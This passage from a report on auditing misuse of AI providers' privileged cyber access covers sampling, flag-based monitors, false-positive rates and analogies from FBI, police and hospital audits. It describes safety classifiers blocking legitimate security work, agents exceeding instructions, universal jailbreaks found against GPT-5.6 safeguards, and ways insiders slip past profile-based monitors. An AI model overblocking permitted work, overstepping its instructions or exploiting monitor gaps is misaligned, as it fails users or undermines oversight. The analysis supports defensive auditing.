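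Deleting old records lowers these odds. If a quarterly audit can cover only the last 30 days of records, the chance of finding a misuser who was active on only one day falls from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent.

Repeating the audit helps detect persistent misuse. If the provider draws a new random sample of 15 of the 75 users each quarter, it has a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^4) of selecting a given misuser at least once in a year. If it works through the list without repeats, it reaches all 75 in five quarters, but anyone it has just reviewed can infer that their next review is a long way off.

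### Sampling riskier tiers more heavily

In stratified sampling, a provider divides its records into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. It can then read a larger share of the records from groups where misuse would do the most damage.

Suppose customers send a million privileged requests a month: 900,000 from a basic tier, 90,000 from a high tier and 10,000 from a top tier for critical systems. The provider can review 10,000 of them. A uniform sample takes 1 per cent of each tier and has a 39 per cent chance of catching a user who makes 50 misuse requests, whichever tier the user is in. The table shows what happens if the provider shifts most of its reviews to the upper tiers.

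| Tier | Requests | Reviewed | Share sampled | Chance of catching 50 misuse requests | Chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 900,000 | 3,000 | 0.33% | 15% | 0.33% |
| High | 90,000 | 5,000 | 5.6% | 94% | 5.6% |
| Top | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | over 99.9% | 20% |

The chance of catching a single disastrous request in the top tier rises from 1 to 20 per cent without any extra reading, but the provider catches fewer than half as many of the basic tier's 50-request misusers as before. That is probably a good trade if the basic tier's safeguards still block the most dangerous work. The provider should never cut a tier's sample to zero, because it could no longer find anything unexpected there.

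Anyone calculating an overall misuse rate from such a sample has to correct for the uneven selection. Each basic-tier request that the reviewers read represents 300 requests, each high-tier one 18 and each top-tier one 5. If they find one case of misuse in the basic tier, five in the high tier and four in the top tier, the estimate is 300 + 90 + 20 = 410 cases per million requests, or 0.041 per cent. Dividing the ten cases by the 10,000 reviews would give 0.1 per cent, more than twice as much. The weighted estimate is imprecise, because nearly three quarters of it comes from the single basic-tier case.

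### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen requests and find no misuse. If a share *p* of all requests were misuse, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − *p*)^3,000. This is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent, and lower for any larger *p*. The provider can therefore be 95 per cent confident that misuse makes up less than about 0.1 per cent of requests.

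Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit for *n* clean records is about 3/*n*. (The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996.) The limit depends on how many records the reviewers read, not on how many exist, so 3,000 clean records give a limit of 0.1 per cent whether they were drawn from one million requests or ten million. If the reviewers recognise only half of the misuse they see, the limit doubles to 0.2 per cent. The calculated limit is also too low if the 3,000 requests come from just a few users, because one person's requests resemble each other.

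A clean sample provides almost no evidence against a single catastrophic case. In a million requests, a misuse rate just under 0.1 per cent would still mean nearly 1,000 cases. If there were exactly one, a random sample of 3,000 would miss it 99.7 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that there was none, reviewers would have to read 950,000 of the million. Estimating the misuse that remains is a larger problem, and random sampling is only one of the tools for it.

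### Audits of FBI searches

Government auditors have long checked authorised users. The Australian government's *Privileged access restrictions and monitoring*, from the Commonwealth Fraud Prevention Centre, recommends reviewing a sample of the times staff used privileged accounts. The best-documented figures come from the FBI.

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. FBI staff can search the part of this collection that the bureau receives. Each search needs a specific factual reason to expect that it will find foreign intelligence, and searches for Americans, called U.S. person queries, must follow extra rules. Congress let the provision lapse on June 12, 2026, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), but collection may continue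 until the court's yearly authorisation expires.

A 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit every search that the FBI labels as a U.S. person query. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) gives the results for the first year. The department's National Security Division reviewed about 9,089 labelled searches and found 127 that broke the rules, or 1.4 per cent. Of these, 68 failed the basic legal standard, 37 of them only because of typing errors. The user lacked a sufficient factual basis for the search in only 18 cases.

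This audit had no sampling error because the reviewers checked all 9,089 searches labelled as involving Americans, but it could not find Americans whom FBI employees had labelled as foreigners. To look for those, the division drew a random sample of 498 searches from May and June 2024 that the FBI had labelled as not involving Americans. Four broke the rules, and two of the four were mislabelled searches for Americans. Those two are 0.4 per cent of the sample, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.4 per cent.

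The division also reviewed 10,667 searches with the same label at 18 field offices and one headquarters division. It found 149 violations, including 64 more mislabelled searches for Americans. One person who followed outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of the 66 mislabelled searches in the two reviews. If the reviewers had missed that person, they would have found only 29. Because of this clustering, a simple calculation from the number of requests overstates the certainty of the result.

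The division uses a form of stratified sampling. It reviews all searches labelled as involving Americans, all batches, and all searches on sensitive subjects such as politicians or journalists. For the rest, it planned to visit the four largest field offices every other year and the others every three or four years, with each review covering 60 to 90 days. Such a search at a smaller office therefore has at most a 4 to 8 per cent chance of falling in a period the division examines on a visit, although occasional samples from across the FBI raise the overall chance of review.

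Random samples are much better at measuring a common fault. The FBI's auditors sampled 2,159 searches from the year to March 2021 and found that 82 per cent met the legal standard. In a second sample of 558 searches, from July 2021 to March 2022, 96 per cent did. If these were simple random samples, the margin of error on each figure is under two percentage points, so chance cannot explain the improvement. In 2023, the court that supervises the programme called later signs of progress encouraging, but added that the Justice Department had examined only a fraction of all searches and might have missed serious violations.

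A complete review became practical partly because the FBI now runs far fewer searches. It ran nearly 3 million U.S. person queries in the year to November 2021, mainly because of one large investigation, and 5,518 in the year to November 2024. No AI provider with a popular product can expect its traffic to fall like that, but a provider with few customers in its top access tier may already be able to review all of that tier's traffic.

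Auditors also could not have sampled some of the FBI's searches, because the FBI kept no record of them. Its main search system had a filter that let users narrow their results to particular people, but the system did not log who used the filter or which people they selected. Justice Department lawyers became aware of the filter in about August 2024 and concluded that each use was a search in its own right. They thought that most of these searches would have met the legal standard, but they had no records to check. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with logging. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) confirms that the logging is now in place.

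The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the programme, argues that nobody can take the reported rise in compliance at face value, because auditors never saw the filter searches. That seems right, although the missing searches could have been more or less compliant than the rest. The 98.9 per cent compliance rate in the official *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) calls for the same caution, because it covers only searches that the FBI labelled as involving Americans and the Justice Department reviewed. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a court ruling that the government has not released criticised similar unlogged filters, and the problem extended to the CIA and the National Security Agency.

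### Audits of police databases

Police officers can look up almost anybody, and some look up former partners, neighbours and celebrities. A February 2013 audit by the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor examined a state website through which police made about 3.8 million searches of driver's licence records in the year to June 2012. State investigations that year established that 88 people had misused the data. The auditor screened the complete log for suspicious patterns instead of drawing a random sample. Over half of all police users had searched for people with their own name or surname, or had looked up one sex disproportionately often.

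The Austin Daily Herald's *Minn. audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016) reports about 11,000 users, so the 88 are 0.8 per cent of them. The true share of misusers could be anywhere between that and more than half, or higher if some left no pattern. Minutes of the Minnesota Legislature (2013) record that the auditors had not determined whether the questionable searches were work or misuse. An officer called Johnson in Minnesota, for example, will look up many other Johnsons for legitimate reasons. The auditors could have narrowed the range by drawing, say, 300 users at random and asking each one's chief to explain a selection of searches. The auditor recommended that police chiefs monitor their staff more actively, since chiefs know who was on duty and what each person was working on.

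*Operation Impala* (2020), the Crime and Corruption Commission's report on seven public bodies in Queensland, Australia, found that the police database, QPRIME, logged every access, but that the police rarely checked the log unless somebody complained. The commission's predecessor had recommended a continuing programme of random and targeted audits in 2000, and almost 20 years later the police had not acted on it. The police commissioner agreed that about one in 75 members of the service misused personal information. The real figure may well have been higher, since the police seldom looked without a complaint. Nobody has shown that the same rate applies to a Red Team grant, but if it did, a grant with the full 75 users would contain one misuser on average, and the audit of 15 users described above would find that person one time in five.

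A senior officer told the commission that manually auditing even a single-digit percentage of searches would be almost impossible because there were so many. The number of searches does limit how well a sample can catch individuals, since the chance of catching someone depends on the share of records that reviewers read, but it does not prevent a sample from measuring how common misuse is. By the rule of three, a random sample of 3,000 searches would have been enough to show whether the rate was above 0.1 per cent, however many million the police ran, provided the reviewers could recognise misuse.

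The commission recommended quarterly audits of the records most at risk, such as those of domestic violence victims, mainly because it thought targeted audits deter misuse best. It also wanted agencies to audit their whole systems, which is sensible because targeted audits find only the kinds of misuse someone has anticipated.

Sampling lets the auditor fix the workload in advance, a practical advantage that the same inquiry illustrates. Gold Coast's public health service used software to flag staff who opened the records of people who shared their name. It identified 1,655 possible breaches in the financial year 2017–18, and 1,635 of them were still awaiting assessment or investigation when the commission held its hearings in November 2019. The service could have finished reviewing a random sample of 200 accesses, though it might have found few breaches.

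### What carries over to AI

The arithmetic and the lesson about labels apply to prompts as well as to database searches. OpenAI's Daybreak customers turn on the looser safeguards request by request. A provider that reviewed only the requests made with those safeguards would be in the same position as the FBI's auditors before they sampled the other group of searches.

The most important difference is that an FBI search for an American has a recorded reason. Before running the search, the user must record the specific facts that justify it and the name of the lawyer who approved it. An auditor can compare the search terms with the approval, look for supporting records and email the user about anything unclear. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that a written reason made it easier to judge whether a search was justified. When the rules did not require one, users sometimes could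 not remember months later why they had searched for someone.

An AI provider usually has only the prompt, because the customer holds the permission for a penetration test. In the formula, *s* is therefore lower for a provider than for the FBI, perhaps much lower, and a larger sample does not raise it.

Providers could ask for a reason too, such as a sentence at the start of each session naming the client and the system under test. The FBI's experience suggests asking for free text rather than a choice from a menu. The bureau at first let staff pick a reason from a menu, but it began to require free text after the supervising court doubted that the menu produced a real statement of facts. One mid-sized field office went further, requiring a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including those for foreigners. Staff there told the inspector general that the extra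 work was reasonable.

A written reason is much weaker evidence if nobody can check it. FBI auditors can check a reason against the bureau's case files, while a provider would need the customer's records or the client's word. Some people will also avoid giving a reason. One FBI employee labelled an American as a foreigner to see the results without writing a justification, even though the search was legitimate.

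The FBI figures also mostly reflect honest mistakes. Of more than 800 cases the bureau judged under its accountability rules between June 2023 and November 2024, it found negligence in six and referred one employee for suspected intentional or reckless misconduct. Typing errors are easy to recognise because nobody tries to hide them. A provider can't assume that its reviewers would do as well as the FBI's against a thief or dishonest tester who tries to hide the misuse.

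### What providers disclose about sampling

OpenAI discloses some sampling under an arrangement called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing. As with Safety Retention, the company can impose this on a particular customer for particular models after written notice. OpenAI then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs, and its staff may not read it unless the law requires them to. Under its Decisions API terms, which follow the same policy as its Responses API terms, the company may retain flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated safety review.

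The statement does not give a sampling rate or specify that the sample is random. If the automated reviewer is perfect, randomly sampling 1 per cent of requests gives a 39 per cent chance of catching a user who makes 50 misuse requests. At a sampling rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 5 per cent. The word "may" also leaves open whether OpenAI samples every such customer.

Under Microsoft's default terms and Google's terms for other firms' advanced models, employees may view only suspicious content, so any random-sample audit of ordinary prompts would have to be automated. Under OpenAI's default terms, human reviewers could do such an audit.

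## Flag-based audits

In a flag-based audit, reviewers read records that a classifier, a rule or a complaint has marked as suspicious. A classifier that checks every request can flag a single misuse of privileged access within seconds, while a random sample will probably miss it. But legitimate security work looks suspicious too, so most of what the reviewers read may be innocent.

### Where flags come from

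Content flags mark what a request or response contains, such as working exploit code. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists tools that produce them, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. A single request can be enough to raise a content flag, but the flag cannot distinguish a tester who has permission from one who sends the same words without it.

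Behaviour flags mark patterns in how someone uses an account, such as a sudden rise in volume or repeated attempts to get past the safeguards. Microsoft scores these patterns by how often its classifiers find harmful content from a customer, how severe that content is, whether the trend is getting worse and whether the conduct looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score because people rarely make them by accident. Behaviour flags are well suited to detecting stolen credentials, since a thief seldom uses an account the way its owner does.

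Rule-based flags mark any record that meets a condition someone wrote in advance. For instance, a provider could flag every Red Team session that starts outside the customer's network. Such a flag is easy to explain to the person it affects. However, Phyo, Furnell and Ifeachor argue in *A Framework for Monitoring Insider Misuse of IT Applications* (2004) that insiders can misuse their access in so many ways, which differ so much between organisations, that no one could write a rule for each and keep the rules up to date.

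Reports from victims, colleagues or other companies can alert a provider to misuse even when the provider has kept none of the content. Hospitals most often discover unauthorised access to records through a patient's complaint, according to CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme. But a complaint usually comes after the harm, and the victim of a computer attack may not know that the attacker used an AI model, or which company provided it.

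### From flag to sanction

Suppose a Microsoft customer's agent writes an exploit for a hospital's booking system. Microsoft's classifiers label the response with a type of harm and a severity. The result adds to the customer's score, and once the indicators suggest abuse, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses for review. An AI model checks whether the flags were right. If its confidence is below a set threshold, or if the automated system is unavailable, an employee may check them instead, using written guidelines. According to Microsoft, the employee retrieves records by request number from a secured workstation after a team manager approves access.

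If the review confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or to fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access if the problem continues, or the abuse is severe or recurring. Reviewing only a sample saves work but lowers recall. If only one of a customer's flagged sessions was misuse and Microsoft reviewed a tenth of them, there would be a 90 per cent chance that nobody checked that session.

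Google has published fewer steps of its process. When its classifiers detect suspicious activity on an ordinary Gemini model, Google Cloud may log the customer's prompts, and authorised employees may assess them and ask the customer for clarification. Because logging may start only after detection, employees may not see what led up to the flag. A customer that fails to address the behaviour can lose access to Google's AI platform or to all of Google Cloud, a severe penalty for a firm that also runs its website and databases there. For other developers' advanced models, where logging is continuous, both Google and the developer run automated tools on the logs.

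OpenAI sets risk thresholds for accounts, with separate ones for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), an account that reaches a threshold may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. Permitted work can also count against an account if it shows signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. Sanctions range from extra monitoring to a ban, with tighter blocking and loss of the most sensitive capabilities in between. OpenAI may also invite the user to apply for trusted access, which makes sense if the user is a defender who never applied.

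Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to accept human review of automated flags by default. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support such review, so Anthropic currently limits the programme there to organisations with an exemption from data retention. As a result, Anthropic's staff presumably cannot read the flagged content of any member using the programme on Bedrock.

### Why most flags are false

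The value of a flag depends on its precision, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be misuse. Let *N* be the number of sessions and *p* the prevalence, which is the share of sessions that are misuse. Let *R* be the classifier's recall and *F* its false positive rate. The classifier then produces *NpR* true flags and *N*(1 − *p*)*F* false ones, so

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Suppose customers run 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are misuse. A classifier with 90 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent flags 9 of the 10, along with about 1,000 legitimate sessions. Its precision is 9/1,009, or 0.9 per cent. Reviewers have to read about 112 flagged sessions for each case of misuse they find.

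Suppose that all million sessions come from approved security testers, whose normal work resembles an attack, and that the classifier flags 20 per cent of their legitimate sessions. That rate is only illustrative, but it shows how quickly the workload grows.

| | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 9 | 9 |
| False flags | about 1,000 | about 200,000 |
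| Precision | 0.9% | 0.0045% |
| Review time at ten minutes a flag | 168 hours | about 33,000 hours |
| Misuse found per session read, compared with a random sample | 890 times as much | 4.5 times as much |

One person could review the flags in the left-hand column in about a month. If the million sessions were a month's traffic, reviewing the flags in the right-hand column would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. Even flags with a precision below 1 per cent can be very useful. In the last row, they let reviewers find misuse 890 times as often as they would by reading random sessions. When misuse is rare, this advantage is roughly *R*/*F*. At a false positive rate of 20 per cent, the advantage nearly disappears, and the provider might do almost as well by choosing the testers' sessions at random.

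This argument comes from research on intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins to computer systems. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users that generates a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 20 records in a million belong to an attack. A detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If recall fell to 70 per cent at the same false alarm rate, 58 per cent of its alarms would still be real. Precision therefore depends far more on the false alarm rate than on recall.

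Axelsson also worried about the people who answer the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false. Nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection, but the inference from other trades was plausible. A reviewer who has dismissed 111 flags in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully, which lowers the audit's recall even though the classifier has not changed.

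A provider can raise the threshold for a flag. In the example with a 0.1 per cent false positive rate, suppose a higher threshold cuts recall to 50 per cent and the false positive rate to 0.001 per cent. Reviewers then get 5 true flags and 10 false ones, so a third of what they read is misuse, but they miss four of the nine cases they would have caught before. Missing that many may be acceptable for minor breaches but not for attacks on power grids, so a provider has reason to set different thresholds for different harms.

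The other common remedy is a second automated check. If an AI reviewer keeps 90 per cent of the true flags and 5 per cent of the false ones, the original 9 true flags and 1,000 false ones fall to about 8 and 50, and precision rises to 14 per cent. With the testers' 200,000 false flags, the same reviewer would still leave 10,000. The gain also depends on the two checks making different mistakes.

### How well existing monitors perform

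OpenAI checks conversations in two stages. A fast classifier picks out those about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides whether the content falls into a prohibited category. For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also trains classifiers on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing. These classifiers can pause a response while another check runs. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, says Anthropic uses a probe to screen the activations in all Claude Opus 5 traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a trained classifier.

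For GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured the two-stage system's recall on a deliberately difficult set of examples. The set included borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real use, cases from the company's investigations, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not seen in practice. Subject experts and employees checked the examples.

| Recall on OpenAI's test set | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
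| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Responses | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The monitor missed about one in five of the cyber cases and one in twenty of the biology cases. OpenAI gives no false positive rate with these figures, so outsiders cannot calculate the monitor's precision from them.

The cyber figures also suggest that a second check may add little. If "overall" counts a case as caught when either the prompt or the response triggers the monitor, two checks with independent errors would catch 95 per cent of cases (1 − 0.251 × 0.202). The actual figure is 80.6 per cent, barely better than checking the responses alone, so the two checks evidently miss mostly the same cases.

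Recall on a fixed test set may be higher or lower than recall in practice. The test cases were harder than ordinary traffic, which would make the measured figure too low, but a determined user can keep trying until something works, which could make it too high. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards in several rounds. In every round, often within hours, it found universal jailbreaks for cyber work, meaning jailbreaks that work on many different requests without being redesigned. The institute had more access than an ordinary attacker, including the monitor's reasoning and exact policy wording. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported.

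A test by the organisation SecureBio shows both kinds of error. Its BioTIER test contains biology requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results with the safeguards on:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests meant for refusal | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Refused, of harmless requests | 1% | 4.7% |

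The results include refusals by the model itself as well as blocks by the safeguards, so they do not measure the monitor alone. Even so, they illustrate a trade-off. If one request in 10,000 should be refused and each refusal counts as a flag, Sol would produce about 66 true flags and 10,000 false ones per million requests, so about one flag in 152 would be true. Astra would produce 83 true flags and 47,000 false ones, so about one in 568 would be true. Astra stops more dangerous requests, but its refusals are weaker evidence against the sender. The real false positive rate may well be lower if SecureBio's harmless requests are closer to the borderline than most people's.

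As with Opus 5.5, Anthropic has accepted some false positives on its Fable models to keep a wide safety margin. When Claude Fable 5 launched, Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, told Axios that the company might divert some legitimate security work away from the model (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Anthropic made a similar choice for the later Fable 5.1.

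That margin varies widely between models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers triggered on 42 per cent of the coding benchmark FrontierBench with Fable 5 but only 5 per cent with Opus 5, with little change in resistance to attacks. If none of the benchmark's tasks is harmful, these are false positive rates, and the 20 per cent assumed above for security testers is plausible. The drop also shows that better classifiers can remove many false alarms with little loss of protection.

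Google and Microsoft describe their abuse monitoring but give no recall or false positive rate for it. Even complete figures would not show how well the monitoring detects misuse of privileged access. OpenAI's test measures whether a monitor recognises dangerous content, but vetted customers have permission to produce much of that content. GPT-6 Astra completes 2.4 per cent of proof-of-concept exploit tasks under its default safeguards and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. A monitor that flagged every such exploit would score well on a content test, but most of the people it flagged would be doing approved work.

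### Flagging departures from the approved scope

Providers can instead flag work that departs from what they approved, whether or not the content is dangerous. The consultant from the first section has permission to attack a bank's website but not the bank's supplier. Both attacks produce exploit code, so a content flag marks both or neither. If the provider has a list of the bank's domains, a simple rule can flag the first command aimed at any other domain.

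Phyo and colleagues proposed this approach for company databases. Their system would record which operations belong to each job, such as those of a bank teller or an account supervisor, and alert an administrator when someone performs an operation outside that job. People with the same duties should use the system in similar ways, so each person's activity can be compared with that of their colleagues. An AI provider could similarly compare a customer's activity with the approved purpose, the systems under test and the team's usual working pattern.

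The gain could be large. In the earlier example of a million sessions by approved testers, 10 involve misuse. A scope rule might catch only 6 of these but flag just 0.5 per cent of legitimate sessions, because a client adds a server or somebody mistypes an address. It would produce about 5,000 false flags instead of the content classifier's 200,000, and one flag in 834 would be true instead of one in 22,000. If the provider reviews only sessions that both the rule and the classifier flag, and their errors are independent, about 1,000 false flags and 5 true ones remain. These rates are invented, but even a rule with mediocre recall can be worth having if it rarely flags legitimate sessions.

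The provider has to know the scope, though, and at present it often has only a general description. An Anthropic approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (September 2026), limits the loosened safeguards to the use cases in the customer's application. Anthropic reserves the right to revoke or narrow them if the customer's activity falls outside those cases. If the use case is "authorised penetration tests for retail clients", a reviewer can question an attack on a power station but can't tell whether a targeted shop is a client. To check that, the provider would need a list of targets for every job. Testing firms may be reluctant to supply one, since it would show an outsider which companies are looking for weaknesses and when.

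Honest work also changes, as when a tester takes on a new client or an incident response team works through the night because an attack has just begun. The team would then get the most flags when an interruption would do the most harm. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, who works in security, compares Anthropic's programme to the checks that banks run on customers, which establish what is normal for a customer so that abnormal activity stands out. Helton complains that the programme rejects commands when a user departs from a baseline by doing something potentially malicious. Many testers routinely use attack techniques, so a useful baseline has to come from the tester's own work, not the average customer's.

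Scope flags are also better at catching impostors than dishonest insiders. Phyo and colleagues point out that an impostor will usually depart further from the profile than its rightful owner does. A patient insider can also extend the profile a little at a time until the system treats misuse as normal. A fixed list of permitted targets avoids this problem because the user's behaviour doesn't change the list, but someone has to keep it up to date.

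To detect agents that exceed their instructions, the provider can use the instructions it already has as the scope for comparison. OpenAI runs a separate monitor on GPT-6 Astra when the model uses tools. The monitor compares the agent's actions and written reasoning with the user's request, looking for signs such as unrequested destructive changes or unauthorised transfers of sensitive data. It can pause or end the conversation automatically, but it runs while the agent works, so some harm may occur first. On some API requests, OpenAI cannot connect the separate steps or pause the work. The monitor could catch an agent that breaks into a second system on its own initiative, but it is much less useful when the user orders the break-in, because the agent is following its instructions.

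### What hospitals have learned from flags

Hospitals have long faced a similar problem. Doctors and nurses need quick access to almost any patient's record, and a few use it to look up colleagues, relatives or celebrities. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that combines personnel data with the record system's logs to flag staff who open the records of co-workers, family members, neighbours or well-known patients. Applying these rules takes no medical judgement, but it does require information about how the employee and the patient are connected, which the access log alone does not contain.

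Boxwala, Kim and colleagues (2011) tested whether statistical models could do better. They used two months of access logs and other hospital data to derive 26 features likely to help identify suspicious access. Privacy officers labelled selected events as suspicious or appropriate. The researchers trained logistic regression and support vector machine models on 1,291 labelled events, then measured recall on a separate set of 58.

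The design has two weaknesses that an AI provider would share. The models learn what privacy officers already regard as suspicious, so they may miss misuse that the officers would not recognise. The sample of 58 events is also too small for a precise estimate. If a model caught 80 per cent of them, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. Because the researchers selected the labelled events, the share of misuse among them is not a reliable guide to its prevalence in the hospital.

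*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* examined simple rules on a much larger scale, using 8 million accesses from a single week. High-risk flags occurred more often than the study's theoretical estimate. Five simple, clinically appropriate reasons for access explained between 16 and 43 per cent of the high-risk accesses. A program could dismiss those automatically, but between 570 and 840 of every 1,000 flags would still need another explanation. Many of the remaining accesses may also be innocent, for reasons that the hospital's data do not include.

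Interviews with staff often supply the missing reason. Michael Restuccia, chief information officer of Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, told Becker's Hospital Review that investigations of suspicious access often find a valid reason, such as a consultation or a new member of the care team. In both examples, someone's duties had changed and the monitoring software did not yet account for it. A testing firm that adds a client or an employee would trigger the same kind of false flag.

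Later evaluations report impressive figures that are hard to apply. *Securing electronic health records against insider threats* reports accuracy of about 99 per cent on labelled data from a UK hospital. Accuracy is the share of all cases a classifier gets right, and it can be almost meaningless when misuse is rare. In the example of a million sessions with 10 cases of misuse, a program that flagged nothing would be 99.999 per cent accurate.

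*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* compared several methods of spotting anomalies in simulated hospital logs. One method had the best precision, 65.5 per cent, and another had the best recall, 97.7 per cent. Precision also depends on how much misuse the researchers simulated, so the same method would be less precise in a real hospital with less misuse. Tests on real audit logs are still rare, according to *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (2026).

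Flags are useless if nobody follows them up. CMS cites a 2013 survey of Minnesota hospitals and clinics with electronic records, in which only about 34 per cent of the hospitals and 57 per cent of the clinics monitored and audited unauthorised access in response to alerts from their record systems.

### How a flag becomes a finding

A flag is a reason to investigate, but before finding misuse, a reviewer has to establish that the work fell outside the access grant. The reviewer would naturally start with the customer's application for access. If a firm declared that it analyses malware for banks and its agent is scanning a water company's control systems, the reviewer has to find out why. The firm may have taken on a new client, an employee may be exceeding the approved purpose, or someone may have stolen the credentials.

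The customer usually has the evidence needed to tell these explanations apart. For a penetration test, this could be the signed authorisation, the list of systems it covers and the dates of the work. The reviewer should check the authorisation with the system's owner, using contact details from an independent source, because a dishonest tester can forge a letter and supply a friend's phone number. If the credentials may have been stolen, the reviewer should write to the customer's administrator rather than the account that sent the requests, since the thief may be reading that account's messages.

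Emailing a dishonest customer to ask for an explanation gives it time to invent one, or to stop and move elsewhere. The provider should therefore preserve the relevant records before making contact, where its terms allow.

A reviewer who confirms a case of misuse should also check the rest of that user's records. CMS describes a hospital employee who misused access to patient records from late 2009 until mid-2011. The hospital dismissed the employee in July 2011 for looking up a doctor who had been shot dead in one of its car parks, but did not check what else the employee had opened. It learned of the other misconduct only when a patient complained.

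Wrongly suspending a defender can do serious harm. A hospital under attack could lose the tool its security team is using to analyse the malware. If the provider suspends the whole organisation, dozens of innocent colleagues also lose access. OpenAI acknowledges that enforcement against accounts is "a coarse tool" and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

How sure a provider should be before it suspends a flagged customer depends on how much harm the suspension could prevent or cause. Let *P* be the probability that the customer is misusing access, *h* the harm that a suspension would prevent if so, and *c* the harm it would do if not. Suspension is worthwhile on average when *Ph* > (1 − *P*)*c*, or equivalently when *P* > *c*/(*c* + *h*). If *h* is 20 times *c*, the provider should suspend when *P* exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

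In the earlier example with a 0.1 per cent false positive rate, a raw flag has a precision of 0.9 per cent, which is too low to justify suspension. A flag that also passes the automated review has a precision of 14 per cent, which is high enough, although six out of every seven customers suspended on that basis would be innocent. This is a strong reason to try a milder response first, such as pausing one agent run, restoring the ordinary blocks for one user or asking the customer to send the authorisation letter within an hour. Each of these lowers *c* while preventing much of the same harm.

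Another option is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes a detection system worthless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Waiting makes sense when a customer might be slowly reselling access, but much less sense when an agent is already inside someone else's network.

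Appeals let a provider correct the remaining mistakes. OpenAI may tell users why it has acted against them. They can appeal by email or through its support service, and the company reverses the sanction if the appeal succeeds. Anthropic gives members of its cyber programme a form for reporting false positives, and its staff review the specific block. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep interrupting some approved users' legitimate work. Rejected applicants can now reapply after seven days. A firm planning next month's tests can tolerate that wait, but a security team that loses access during an attack needs an answer within hours.

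A provider can also learn from successful appeals which flags were wrong, but these appeals are a biased sample. A large security firm will probably appeal, while an individual researcher may give up or switch to another company's model. Nobody appeals a silent flag, because the user doesn't know about it. A provider that relied on appeals alone would therefore almost certainly underestimate its false positive rate.

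## Finding misuse spread over sessions and accounts

Some misuse leaves no single record that a classifier or reviewer would flag. The Next Web reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest that the person is preparing an attack. To detect this, a provider needs cross-session monitoring, which is the automated analysis of related requests together across sessions, accounts or time.

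Suppose a harmful project needs five pieces of work that each look ordinary. A monitor that judges each request alone cannot connect them, because the text of a request is the same whether or not the sender already has the other pieces, just as it is the same whether or not a tester has permission. The provider therefore has to find out whether anyone has collected all five.

### How a monitor remembers

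A monitor can track a user's activity across sessions by keeping a running summary. After each session, a program updates a short description of what the user has been doing, and a model reads it alongside the next session. This takes much less computation than rereading months of records, but the program has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter. For example, a question about remote access may not be worth keeping unless the same person also asks about a weakness in somebody's software.

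A risk score is more compact. Each suspicious event adds points to the user's total, and a reviewer examines the account when the total passes a threshold. The points usually have to fade over time, or every busy customer would eventually pass it. If each event adds one point and the total halves every 30 days, a user with one event a week levels off at about 6.7 points, while a user with one event every 30 days never gets past 2. The faster the points fade, the closer together suspicious events must be for the total to pass the threshold.

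### Ten weak signals

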